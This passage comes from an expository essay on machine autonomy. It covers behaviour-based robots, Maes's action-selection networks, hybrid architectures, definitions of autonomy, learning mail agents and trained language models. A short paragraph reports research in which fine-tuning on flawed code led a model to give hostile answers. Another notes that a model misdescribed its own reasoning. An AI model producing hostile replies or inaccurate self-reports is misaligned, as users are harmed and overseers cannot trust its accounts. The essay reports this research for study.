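| 2 | Pathplan | Sends headings towards the end of the chosen path |
| 2 | Integrate | Adds up the robot's actual movements |

### A robot meets a person

Suppose the robot is standing still in a corridor. After a few seconds Whenlook inhibits wandering, so the robot stays still while another module looks for a clear path. Brooks intended to use a pair of cameras for this but had to use sonar instead. The module finds a clear path five metres long, and Pathplan sends the path's heading to Avoid, suppressing any heading from Wander.

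Avoid treats the heading as a pull and adds the pushes from the walls. A push weakens with the square of the distance, so an object half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one a metre away. The pushes from the walls on either side roughly cancel out, so Avoid sends Turn a heading close to the original. This message also suppresses any command from Runaway. Turn rotates the robot and passes the distance to Forward, which starts the wheels.

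After the robot has moved two metres, a person steps in front of it. Avoid can't steer round the person yet, because Turn ignores new commands during a movement. Collide detects something directly ahead and sends a halt signal, which makes Forward stop the robot. Once the robot has stopped, Turn accepts commands again. The total force from Feelforce now includes a strong push away from the person, so Avoid produces a heading to one side and the robot moves round them.

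Integrate has been adding up the robot's movements, including the detour, so Pathplan still has an estimate of where the path ends and sends headings towards it. When the robot is close enough, Pathplan stops sending headings and no longer suppresses Wander, so the robot goes back to wandering.

In Brooks's tests, the robot detoured when people walked in front of it and still reached its target, even if it had to squeeze between obstacles. No module contained a description of a person or a plan for getting around one.

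Sometimes a sonar error gave the robot a target on the far side of a wall. The robot would then drive towards the wall until the pull of the target and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. It stopped there because Avoid ignores very small movements. After a few seconds Whenlook would start a new search, as it does whenever the robot is idle, and the robot would set off somewhere else. It could therefore leave the wall even though no part of it had detected that the target was unreachable.

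The robot ran for several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks admitted that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly". Nobody could give it orders, but when only its lowest layer was running, two people could herd it through doorways by walking towards it.

Most of this first robot's computing took place on a separate machine connected by radio, so the robot was not autonomous by the rule Brooks's laboratory later followed, although nobody was steering it. It also depended entirely on its designer, who had chosen every module, wire and time limit.

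### Behaviour that no single module produces

Another robot from this tradition, built by Maja Mataric, followed walls using two modules. One steered the robot towards the wall when the distance was above a threshold, and the other steered it away when the distance was below a threshold. Together they kept the robot moving along the wall, but, as Maes points out, neither module was responsible for wall-following.

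Researchers call such behaviour emergent, meaning that it comes from simpler parts interacting with each other and with their surroundings. Beside a large round pillar, for example, the same two rules would presumably have sent the robot round in circles.

Connell's robot Herbert took the idea much further. Its task was to wander round offices, find a soda can, pick it up and carry it back to the robot's starting point. Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour modules sent each other no messages. When it found a can, it lined itself up and stopped. The arm began to reach when its modules detected that the wheels were no longer turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand the robot a can.

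Herbert found its way home by following rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It used one set of rules when its hand was empty and another when it was full. Brooks noted that Herbert seemed to plan paths and build maps, though it did neither.

An observer who thought Herbert had a map would make wrong predictions about its behavior. A robot with a map should be able to find another way home if somebody closed a door, but Herbert had only its rules about doors. If someone handed Herbert a can halfway through its search, its closed fingers would switch it to the rules for going home.

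### Maes's network

The designer of a subsumption robot hard-wires which modules override which others. In *How to Do the Right Thing*, Maes (1989) wanted the agent to decide this while it was running, taking its goals into account.

Maes's agent is also a collection of modules, but each module includes a description of its own action, much as in a classical planner. The description lists the conditions that must hold before the module can act, the facts its action should make true, and the facts it should make false. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) gives the example of a module for picking up a board. The module can act only when the board is within reach and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the board is in the hand and no longer counts as within reach, and the hand is no longer empty.

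These lists determine how the modules are linked. Picking up the board makes sanding possible, so the two have a link. Putting the board down would make sanding impossible, so those two have a link of the opposite kind. Each module also has a number, its activation, which shows how relevant it is at the moment. At every step the agent recalculates each module's activation:

new activation = decay (old activation + S + G − P + F + B − C)

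- S comes from the situation: a module gains activation for each of its conditions that the agent observes to be true.
- G comes from the goals: a module gains activation if its action would achieve one, in proportion to the strength of that goal.
- P protects goals already achieved: a module loses activation if its action would undo one.
- F spreads forward: a module that could act now passes a fraction of its activation to modules whose missing conditions it would fulfil.
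- B spreads backward: a module that can't act yet passes a fraction of its activation to modules that could supply what it lacks.
- C handles conflicts: a module takes activation away from any module that would undo one of its own true conditions.

Decay then scales the activation levels down so that their total stays within bounds. A module qualifies if all its conditions hold and its activation is above a threshold. The qualifying module with the highest activation fires, meaning that it carries out its action. If no module qualifies, the threshold falls, for example by 10%, and the agent repeats the calculation. Once a module has fired, its activation returns to zero and the threshold returns to its starting value.

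A robot has a free hand, a sander fixed to its other arm, and a board within reach. It has three modules, PICK-UP, SAND and PUT-DOWN, and its goal is a sanded board. The numbers in this example are invented. Each true condition is worth 5, and the goal is worth 40. A module passes half its activation backward and a fifth forward, and subtracts half its activation from a module it conflicts with. No level can fall below zero, decay limits the total to 50, and the threshold starts at 20.

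| Step | PICK-UP | SAND | PUT-DOWN | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 0 | 20.0 | Nothing fires |
| 2 | 16.1 | 33.1 | 0.8 | 18.0 | Nothing fires |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 1.6 | 16.2 | PICK-UP fires |
| 4 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 0 | 20.0 | SAND fires |

At step 1, SAND has the most activation but can't fire because the robot isn't holding the board. PICK-UP could act, but it has only the 10 points from its two true conditions. At step 2, PICK-UP keeps those 10, gains another 10 from the situation and receives 20 from SAND, for 40 in total. SAND reaches 82 and PUT-DOWN reaches 2, bringing the total across modules to 124. Decay then multiplies each value by 50/124, so PICK-UP ends the step at 16.1.

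At step 3 the threshold falls below PICK-UP's activation, and the robot picks up the board. If the threshold had stayed at 20, PICK-UP's activation would have levelled off at about 17.8 and the robot would never have moved. The robot can now either sand the board or put it down, but SAND takes away all of PUT-DOWN's activation, and the robot starts sanding.

The robot picked up the board because activation flowed backward from SAND to PICK-UP. An observer would say it did so in order to sand the board, but the network contains no such plan. A higher starting threshold gives activation more time to spread along a chain of actions before any of them fires, so the agent looks further ahead but acts more slowly. Other settings make it respond more to its goals or more to its current situation.

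The goals in Maes's network are explicit, unlike the built-in goals of most subsumption robots, so a person could change one without rewiring the agent. But this gives an operator only limited influence. If someone deleted the goal in the example, PICK-UP would still fire within two steps, because the board would still be within reach and the hand still empty. An operator who cancels a task therefore can't assume that such a robot will do nothing.

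### Where the new agents failed

Subsumption robots were a striking success at first. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998), who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote that they were soon speeding round the laboratory while planning robots were still working on their plans. But he also saw a "capability ceiling" in Herbert. There was no record of Herbert completing the whole can-collecting task without a flaw, and no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities.

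Brooks gives a more favorable account, in which Herbert picked up cans more than 100 times, drove about reliably for many hours, and once completed the whole task. Its computer chips also worked loose in their sockets after 15 minutes or less on average, a problem that the architecture didn't cause. In both accounts, each part worked well alone, but the full sequence very rarely succeeded.

The robot Herbert was designed to work without memory, which caused trouble when it reached for a can. Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* describes how the robot's arm blocked its view of the can, so the searching behaviour took over from the grasping one. The solution was a timer that let the grasping behaviour suppress the others for a while. In effect, the timer gave the robot a brief memory that it was picking something up.

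Behaviour-based robots could have more memory than this. Toto, another of Mataric's robots, learned a map of the landmarks in an office. Each landmark had its own small group of modules, linked to those for neighbouring landmarks. To send the robot to a landmark, a higher layer activated that landmark, and the signal spread through the map to the robot's current position, where it gave a recommended direction. Toto could therefore follow a route it had worked out from experience without a central planner.

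The layers also caused trouble. Ralph Hartley, whose 1991 criticism Gat quotes at length, found that nobody could design the layers independently, because upper ones interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. A small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, could mean redesigning the whole controller. Brooks's remedy was to let behaviours communicate through the world, as Herbert's wheels and arm did. Hartley rarely found this useful, because very similar situations could require different actions in different contexts. Sometimes the lower layer should have overridden the higher one, but the architecture had no good way to allow this.

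Maes called the results of scaling up "a disaster" for most of the proposed designs. The wiring that decided between modules often turned into "spaghetti". Agents could also get stuck repeating an action that had no effect, because they kept no record of what they had already tried.

Maes's own network had different weaknesses. The designer had to describe correctly what each action would do, and any mistake in the description carried over into the agent's behaviour. The settings were sometimes very hard to tune by hand, so Maes built a second network to adjust the first. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* points out that modules also could not pass details to one another. A robot with two boards to sand would therefore need separate modules for each board, or some other way of tracking which board an action applied to.

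Toby Tyrrell tested Maes's network in 1993 on a simulated animal that had to eat, keep warm, avoid two kinds of predator, sleep at home at night and mate as often as possible. Each simulation lasted up to ten days, with thousands of decisions a day. Several designs that arranged actions in a hierarchy, from general activities down to single movements, did substantially better than the network. The animal controlled by the network tended to start one sequence of actions and then switch to a related one. It was also slow to take the last step, such as eating, because an action at the end of a chain has fewer neighbours to pass it activation.

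Maes replied that no method of action selection is best in general, and that Tyrrell had used a single environment and task. That limits what the comparison proves. But Maes had designed the network for cases like this one, an animal with many conflicting needs, so Tyrrell's test is hard to dismiss as unfair.

### A planner above the reflexes

Some of these problems came from discarding too much of classical AI, and in the early 1990s several groups put a planner back. Gat explains this choice in terms of a robot's memory. A planning robot that acts on an outdated model can drive in the wrong direction, and someone has to chase it to press the emergency stop, a problem called "running researcher syndrome". A purely reactive robot has the opposite problem because it doesn't remember what it has sensed. If sound glances off a wall and no echo returns, the robot acts as if the wall were gone,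 a mistake it could avoid by remembering the wall for a moment.

Two small robots, Tooth in 1989 and the outdoor Rocky III a year later, were an early improvement. Tooth searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. The upper layers of its program sent advice or instructions to the lower ones but did not override their results. Both robots completed many dozens of trials without failing, although their task was easier than Herbert's. However, giving them a different task required rewriting the program.

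Three groups then arrived at much the same solution, more or less independently. Gat's version, ATLANTIS, had three parts that ran at the same time. A controller linked sensors to motors in fast loops for jobs such as following a wall, while a deliberator handled slow work such as planning a route. Between them, a sequencer selected which of the controller's behaviours to switch on and could base this on what had happened so far. R. James Firby had described such a three-layer design in a 1989 thesis, along with the Reactive Action Packages that several groups adopted for the middle layer. These packages prescribe how to carry out a task under varying conditions, including what to do if the first attempt fails.

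Suppose such a robot has to deliver a parcel to an office. The deliberator works out a route, the sequencer switches on corridor-following, and the controller then keeps the robot clear of the walls. If a trolley blocks the corridor, the controller only has to detect that the robot has stopped making progress. Gat made this a design rule, arguing that an algorithm for a real robot can't be made infallible but can be made to detect its own failures. The sequencer can then try the other side of the corridor and, if that fails too, request a new route from the deliberator.

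Brooks argued that hybrid systems gained a little performance from their reactive part but only postponed the limits of classical reasoning, and he expected his own approach to eventually cover the whole of intelligence. The builders of working robots mostly used hybrid designs anyway. By the late 1990s, according to Bryson, the leading layered design was probably 3T, which combined Firby's packages with a planner. It controlled laboratory robots and took over from human remote operators in steering mechanical arms that handled hazardous substances. *On autonomous robots* (Bekey, 1998) describes a robot called Helpmate that carried food trays through hospitals, using a map to find the right room and taking the lift when necessary. A job like this needs both a route through the building and quick reactions to people in the corridor.

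With a planner, an operator could also give the robot a new task without rebuilding it. Such a robot could be at least as independent of its operator during a task as Herbert was, but between tasks the operator could once again tell it what to do.

### Predicting a machine that has no plan

Maes had accepted that users might be unable to look inside an agent and find what was responsible for a piece of behaviour. Nothing about these machines was secret, and anyone could read the two rules of Mataric's wall-follower in a minute. But a reader could not predict from the rules alone what the robot would do, because that depended on the walls.

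To predict what such a robot would do, a person therefore had to understand its surroundings as well as its program. Maes wrote that proving anything about an agent's performance requires modeling the environment too, and that researchers in 1994 were far from being able to prove in general how a network of modules would behave. Brooks listed as an open problem how to show that a robot would follow a particular wall and not wander off, even for stated starting conditions and a limited range of surroundings. Rosenschein and Kaelbling could prove that their circuits chose the right actions, but only by restricting goals and sensor readings to yes-or-no values.

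Explaining a mistake afterwards was hard as well. Several behaviours might be active at once, or switching rapidly, and Brooks admitted that it was often hard to tell which of them had produced a given series of actions. A doctor who doubted one of MYCIN's questions could type WHY and then object to the rule behind it. If one of these robots turned the wrong way, the cause might be a combination of sound rules that nobody had tried together in that place.

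Maes judged agents by whether they were good enough for their environment and task. This was a reasonable standard for a small laboratory robot, since its builders could watch it for a few hours and switch it off if it misbehaved. It is much less useful to someone who has to decide beforehand whether a machine is safe in a building it has never entered. A hybrid robot is somewhat easier to assess in advance, because a person can read the deliberator's plan before the robot sets off. But the plan gives only the route, and the controller still determines how the robot moves near people.

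## Independence from the designer: learning and self-generated control

For some researchers, a system is autonomous to the extent that its behaviour comes from its own experience rather than from what its designer built in. They would not have called Herbert autonomous, even though it fetched soda cans without an operator, because Connell had written every rule it followed, down to which way to turn at a door.

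### Automatic and autonomous

Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones. An automatic system steers itself along a path that somebody else has laid down, whereas an autonomous system also lays down at least part of the path. *Autonomy*, a paper by Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, summarises the argument as requiring an autonomous system to be automatic and also able to form and adapt its behaviour while operating. By this test, classical AI systems and most robots are only automatic, because their designers still control what they do.

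A cart that follows a painted line across a factory floor finds the line again if a bump knocks it sideways. But if someone stacks crates on the line, the cart stops there every morning until an engineer repaints the floor. If it switched to another aisle after a few blocked mornings, it would begin to meet Steels's condition.

Ziemke and Sharkey (2001), in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals*, applied the same test to Brooks's robots. The original architecture could not learn, so they called such robots autonomous in operation but "heteronomous", meaning governed by someone else's laws. Toto, which learned its own map of an office, is a partial exception.

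Russell and Norvig put this view into their 1995 textbook, in which a system is autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They imagined a clockmaker who knew that a customer would fly to Australia on a certain date and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would belong to the clockmaker. They also used a dung beetle to show that built-in behaviour works only as long as the assumptions behind it hold. The beetle carries a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away en route, it goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it.

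Russell and Norvig asked for only partial independence from the designer. An agent with no built-in knowledge would have to act at random at first, so they recommended giving it enough knowledge to get by until it had learned more, just as a young animal has reflexes that help it survive while it learns.

Their definition is looser than it looks, because "experience" can include current sensor readings. Their extreme example of an agent without autonomy ignores its sensors altogether. A thermostat responds to its sensor, so it has a little autonomy by their definition and none by Steels's. Some later definitions explicitly require learning. In *Are Disembodied Agents Really Autonomous?*, Chella quotes one by Thórisson and Helgasson that says an autonomous system handles unforeseen variations through automatic learning. Chella thought their paper still left open when an agent is really autonomous.

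### Can a deterministic machine be autonomous?

An obvious objection is that a program and its inputs determine everything a computer does, so even a learned response goes back to the designer, who wrote the learning program. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) replied that the same reasoning would deny autonomy to a dog. On the standard scientific view, animals are physical systems that obey physical laws, and quantum effects make no difference at their scale. If a dog is still autonomous, determinism alone can't disqualify a machine.

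They asked instead why people see a mind of its own in a dog, and perhaps in a worm, but not in a chess computer that beats almost everyone. They answered that the chess computer has a single overall goal, winning, and everything else it pursues is a step towards that. An autonomous system has several independent goals and selects which to pursue next.

The system should also never finish some of these goals. If a mother asks her son to do the dishes, he reaches the goal when the sink is empty. But if a butler tells a maid to always keep clean dishes in the cabinet, the goal becomes active again whenever the cabinet runs low. Covrigaru and Lindsay called the second kind of goal homeostatic and thought a system needs such goals to keep itself going over time.

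They considered it irrelevant to autonomy whether a goal was built in or acquired later. The operating system UNIX acquires a new goal every time a user starts a process, but few people would call it autonomous. A person who chooses between television and the cinema chooses autonomously even if both options have been available for years.

Covrigaru and Lindsay included one kind of independence from the designer, "freedom from programming", among their ten criteria. A system meets this criterion if, once it is running, outsiders can influence it only through its senses, so it can have teachers but needs no programmer. However, this freedom begins only when the system is switched on. A robot with every response built in could satisfy the criterion without learning anything, so their account is a much weaker test of independence from the designer than Steels's.

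They also held that whether something is autonomous depends on the observer, and counted smooth movement as evidence of autonomy. They suspected that a chess robot with deft fingers would make sceptics hesitate, while one with jerky pulleys would not. They were probably right about the sceptics, but the fingers have no bearing on who or what controls the robot's choices. Their reply to the determinist doesn't depend on this part of the account.

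### Boden's two intuitions

In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (1993) approached autonomy through the worry that people have no real control over what they do. In interviews that Studs Terkel published in 1974, American workers with no control over their jobs described themselves as machines or robots. Boden thought many people feared AI because it seemed to show that everyone was a machine in this sense.

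But AI researchers disagreed about what reduces an agent's control over its own behavior. In classical AI, as in ordinary thinking, a creature has less autonomy the more its surroundings determine what it does. Simon's ant, for example, has little control over its route, because its winding path comes mostly from the shape of the beach. The new roboticists had the opposite intuition, that a machine is autonomous when it responds directly to the world and is a puppet if it carries out a plan prepared in advance.

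Boden's solution was that autonomy has several dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- **History.** A response may depend only on the present state of the world, or it may pass through inner mechanisms that past experience has shaped. Two creatures with different pasts will then behave differently in the same place.
- **Origin.** The mechanisms that control behaviour may come from outside, or the system may have generated them itself.
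- **Reflection.** The system may or may not be able to examine its own mechanisms and change them selectively, in the light of its wider interests or the details of the problem.

The classical and roboticists' intuitions can both be right because they concern different things. The classical intuition is about whether a creature uses its past, which a creature that only reacts to its surroundings does not do. The roboticists' intuition is about where a plan comes from, and a preset plan usually comes from somebody else.

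Origin is easy to confuse with history, because experience shapes mechanisms too. Boden distinguishes behaviour that emerges as a system organises itself from behaviour that the designer deliberately prepared. One example comes from Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, who used simulated evolution to develop insect-like robots with whiskers and two eyes. The robots evolved in ways nobody had planned. If a task didn't require the whiskers, the connections to them could disappear over the generations, and the eyes could take over that part of the artificial brain. In a very simple task, even one of the eyes could drop out.

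Many learning robots of the 1990s used a neural network, which Ziemke and Sharkey describe as a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal passing through it. Learning adjusts the weights until the network turns sensor readings into suitable motor commands. The table rates such a robot, a thermostat and a planning robot on the three dimensions.

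| System | History | Origin | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost none: it responds to the present temperature | Imposed by the maker | None: the owner turns the dial |
| Planning robot, such as Shakey | Considerable: it acts on a stored model and plan | It produces its own plans, but the designer wrote the planner | Some: it can replace a failed plan, but not its way of planning |
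| Robot with a learning network | Considerable: past trials have changed its weights | Mixed: the weights come from experience, the network and the learning rule from the designer | Little: learning alters the weights, but the robot doesn't examine them |

No machine in the table scores high on every dimension. The learning robot scores higher on origin, and the planning robot scores higher on reflection. Boden considered classical AI the most helpful approach to conscious deliberation because it had studied problem-solving on several levels, and she considered ants and artificial ants irrelevant to the subject. The account provides no way to weigh the dimensions against each other, so we can't use it to decide which of the two robots is more autonomous overall.

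It also weakens the roboticists' case for their robots. According to Boden, they called their artificial insects autonomous because the behaviour came from the robot's physical structure rather than from complex software imposed by a human. But human engineers designed most of these structures by hand at the time, so the robots were no more independent of their designers than the planners they were meant to replace.

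Self-generated mechanisms can be very hard to explain. Boden describes a program by Karl Sims that displayed twenty images at a time. A person picked one or two, and the program randomly altered or combined the short formulas that produced them to make the next twenty. Sims could read the formula for any image, but he couldn't always say why it produced that image, partly because several things had changed at once.

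### An assistant that learned by watching

Interface agents of the period, programs that helped people use other software, show how learning could take over part of a designer's job. Maes mentions experiments in which such agents learned their tasks by observing and imitating users. Maes and Robyn Kozierok described two of these agents, one for scheduling meetings and one for electronic mail, in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993).

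Other researchers had tried building such assistants from rules. Either users wrote the rules, which most people can't or won't do, or an expert wrote them in advance, which took a lot of work and produced rules that suited no user exactly. Maes and Kozierok's agents started with very little knowledge of the user's habits. They learned from watching the user, from corrections when they did something wrong, and from made-up examples that the user supplied.

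Whenever the user dealt with a message, the mail agent stored the action with a description of the situation, including the sender and the words in the subject line. When a new message arrived, the agent calculated its distance from every stored situation by adding up the differences between their features. Features that had better predicted the user's past actions counted for more. The agent then compared the actions the user had taken in the closest few situations, gave more weight to the nearer ones, and predicted the action with the highest total.

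The agent also calculated how confident it was:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ / n₁) ÷ (d₂ / n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) / m

Here m is the number of situations the agent consults. Of those close enough to count, n₁ support the predicted action and n₂ support something else, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest situation in each group. Confidence is high if the supporting situations are many and close and the others are few and distant. The last factor lowers confidence when the agent has seen few situations like the new message. A negative result counts as zero.

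The user set two thresholds. Above the "do-it" threshold, the agent acted by itself and reported afterwards. Between the "tell-me" threshold and the do-it threshold, it suggested the action and waited for approval. Below the tell-me threshold, it did nothing and went on watching. Suppose a user has set the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.9 and the agent consults five past messages. With invented distances, three predictions that it should file a message would come out like this:

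| Similar past messages | Calculation | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 filed (nearest 0.2), 1 deleted (0.8) | (1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.8) × 5/5 | 0.94 | Files the message |
| 3 filed (nearest 0.4), 2 deleted (nearest 0.5) | (1 − 0.133 ÷ 0.25) × 5/5 | 0.47 | Suggests filing it |
| 1 filed (0.2), 1 deleted (0.8), no others close enough | (1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 2/5 | 0.30 | Does nothing |

A cautious user could choose a higher do-it threshold for deleting messages than for filing them. The thresholds are an early example of adjustable autonomy, in which the division of control between person and machine can change during operation. A user could also ask for the reason behind a suggestion, and the agent would display the similar cases. MYCIN's WHY command had printed a rule with its author's name, but this agent based its suggestions on the user's own past decisions rather than on rules someone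 had written.

These agents depended less on their designers than an expert system did, but more on their users, so independence from the designer and independence from the operator can change in opposite directions. If a user regularly ignored messages from the tax office, the agent would learn to ignore them too. The designers still decided which features the agent recorded, and this limited what it could learn. If a user turned down meetings on mornings after a night shift, an agent with no record of shifts could not learn that the shifts were the reason.

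### Measuring autonomy in bits

A few researchers have tried to calculate how far a system determines its own behaviour. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues proposed one measure in *Autonomy: An information theoretic perspective* (2008). In simplified form, it is

A = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

where S is the system's present state, S′ its next state and E the environment. H stands for uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is how uncertain the next state remains for someone who knows only the environment. The second is how uncertain it remains once that person also knows the system's own state. The difference is what the system itself contributes.

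A hypothetical heater is either on or off, in a hall that is equally likely to be cold or warm each minute. The heater is too weak to affect the hall's temperature.

| Control of the heater | H(S′ \| E) | H(S′ \| S, E) | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: on if cold, off if warm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss every minute | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Timer: on and off in alternate minutes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The thermostat scores zero because the temperature fully determines what it does. The coin toss also scores zero, as it should, because randomness is not self-control. The timer scores one bit because only its own state predicts what it will do next.

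A lamp with a push button is a harder case for the measure. Each press turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. If somebody presses the button in a random half of the minutes, the lamp's next state can't be predicted from the presses alone, but it can be predicted from the presses and the lamp's present state together. The lamp therefore scores one bit, the same as the timer, even though it never changes unless someone presses the button. Bertschinger and colleagues recognised that when an effect depends on a combination of system and environment, it cannot be credited to either one alone.

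The measure can also penalize learning. Suppose the thermostat leaves the heater as it was whenever the hall is mild, and that cold, mild and warm are equally likely. This gives it a simple memory. If we take only the present temperature into account, it scores a third of a bit, because its own state affects what it does next only when the hall is mild. But Bertschinger and colleagues' measure also takes account of the environment's history. If we know the last two temperatures, the score falls to a ninth of a bit, and with a longer record it approaches zero, because the thermostat's memory depends only on earlier temperatures.

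A robot that learned everything from experience, by a fixed rule and from a known starting point, would also score close to zero, because anyone with a complete record of what had happened to it could calculate its next move. The timer, whose maker fixed all of its behaviour, would still score a full bit. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the robot is the more autonomous of the two. The formula has no term for the designer, so it measures independence from the environment rather than from the designer.

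### Trained models

A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights. Its developers choose the network's structure, the training text and what further training will reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, so nobody writes the resulting behaviour as a set of rules.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the approximate size of the answer, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. No engineer designed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. On Boden's dimensions, the model largely generated the mechanism itself but, at least in this case, did badly on reflection, because it described the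 mechanism incorrectly.

Choosing the training data carefully doesn't guarantee a particular result either. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained no hostility, but the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so in about a fifth of its replies to one selected set of questions. The effect did not appear when the training examples asked for flawed code for a lesson on security.

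Such a model is less clearly autonomous in Steels's sense. He required a system to adapt its behaviour while operating, but developers usually keep a model's weights fixed once people are using it. The model can still adjust to what it reads during a conversation, but those fixed weights determine how it adjusts. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the model is highly autonomous if its training counts as experience, but less so if training is part of its construction, because most of its behaviour was in place before it began work.

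van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, offer a way to decide. They distinguish systems that are merely "self-driven", such as a robotic laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments, from systems whose actions are authentic. An action is authentic if it goes back to what this particular individual has experienced and learned. A single-celled organism keeps itself going, but its reaction to light depends on its kind and not on its own past. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, and suggested combining them with a design that stores and uses memories. Copies of a model all start with the same weights, so a copy can get a history of its own only from what happens during use, for instance from notes that it keeps between tasks.

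Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, sets a stricter standard for autonomy. A system has weak autonomy if it chooses its own means to goals that come from outside. To have strong autonomy, it must also be able to rebuild how it evaluates its options, including its goals, and not just adjust its parameters. The proposal is conceptual, and Yamada doesn't test it on trained models, but it makes clear that a model can acquire unplanned behaviour in training without being able to revise itself.

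Unplanned behaviour alone can cause difficulties for designers. Müller (2012), reporting on a European conference about autonomy, held that a system more independent of its makers and users is less under their control but interacts better with the world. Luck and d'Inverno warn in *Autonomy* that such independence can often be bad, and that autonomy could be very dangerous in tank or missile control, for example. Developers can always influence a trained model by training it again. But they can't find and rewrite a faulty rule, as MYCIN's programmers could, and Betley and colleagues' experiment shows that training aimed at one kind of behaviour can change others. Developers therefore have to retest the model after each correction, including on subjects the correction wasn't meant to affect.

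## Whose goals the system pursues

The mail assistant that Maes and Kozierok built worked out its own way of filing messages, but it did so because its user wanted them filed. A machine can work without step-by-step instructions, and develop methods its designer never wrote, while pursuing only someone else's goals. Several researchers in the 1990s thought that whose goals a system pursues was the part of autonomy that mattered most. They held that a system is autonomous only if its goals are in some sense its own.

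### "Internal or external goals" and "its own agenda"

Two definitions from the mid-1990s seem to disagree about whether an autonomous system's goals must be its own. Randall Beer wrote in 1995 that an autonomous agent is "any embodied system designed to satisfy internal or external goals by its own actions" during long-term interaction with its surroundings. Under this definition, an agent can be autonomous even if someone else supplied its goals. Froese and colleagues quote the definition in *Autonomy* and add that Beer meant it to cover at least all animals and autonomous robots.

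In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions that researchers and companies were using and asked whether an ordinary payroll program would meet them. Their own definition describes a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. The payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its output doesn't normally change its next input, and because it is inactive between runs. A spell checker that corrects text as the user types might meet it.

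| System | Beer | Franklin and Graesser |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Seems to pass: its goal is the temperature the householder chose | Passes, as Franklin and Graesser accept |
| Delivery robot | Passes: the address is an external goal, a charged battery an internal one | Passes on the goals its designers built in, though this afternoon's address is a doubtful case |
| Person | Passes, if "designed" can include the work of evolution | Passes: evolved drives supply the agenda |

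The results hardly differ, because Franklin and Graesser allow an agenda to consist of either evolved drives or goals that another agent built in. An agenda therefore counts as the system's "own" if it is inside the system, regardless of who wrote it. Froese and colleagues conclude that writers who use words such as "goal" and "agenda" this way generally mean them as loose metaphors.

Neither definition distinguishes the delivery robot from a human courier carrying the same parcel. The courier took the job for the wages, could have turned it down, and will stop caring about the parcel if the customer cancels. An account of whose goals an agent pursues should address this difference.

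### Castelfranchi: autonomous from whom, and for what

Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, asked in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) which features of an agent's design make it autonomous. He treated autonomy as a relation, so that an agent is always autonomous *from* something. His later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), specify that X is autonomous from Y in a given context and with regard to a given goal. For example, a delivery robot might be autonomous from its dispatcher in choosing a route but not in opening a locked door, and during a fire drill it might not be allowed to choose its route either.

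An agent can be autonomous from the stimuli that reach it. A billiard ball moves when another ball hits it, whereas an agent's response depends on its beliefs and goals, which Castelfranchi called "cognitive reactivity". The same stimulus leads the agent to act if it shows that a goal is unsatisfied, but not if it shows that the goal is satisfied. In the slides he adds that an agent's behaviour depends on the future it anticipates. A thermostat has a little of this autonomy, because at 18 degrees it turns the heating on if the dial is at 20 and leaves it off if the dial is at 16. But it doesn't anticipate the future, and somebody else sets its target temperature.

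An agent can also be autonomous from other agents, and Castelfranchi's best-known distinction divides this autonomy into two kinds. An agent has executive autonomy if it is free to choose how to pursue a goal that someone else has set. It has motivational autonomy if it has its own goals and adopts other agents' goals only for its own reasons. The courier has both kinds. The delivery robot has only executive autonomy, as did the remote manipulators of the 1970s that planned their own movements once the operator had named a task.

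For Castelfranchi, a motivationally autonomous agent need not be selfish. In the 2011 slides, X adopts Y's goal if X comes to want something *because* X believes that Y wants it, and keeps wanting it only as long as X believes this. The motive may be altruistic, though he thought this rare. It may be instrumental, as with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who provide our dinner out of self-interest. Or it may be cooperative, when the two agents need each other to achieve a shared goal.

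An agent can therefore come to pursue someone else's goal in two ways. If an engineer writes a new goal into a robot's memory, the robot has made no choice, and Castelfranchi classes the goal as imposed. If the engineer instead gives the robot an order that it could disobey, and it has some motive for complying, the robot has adopted the goal. The robot's movements may be identical in both cases.

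### A request passes through the double filter

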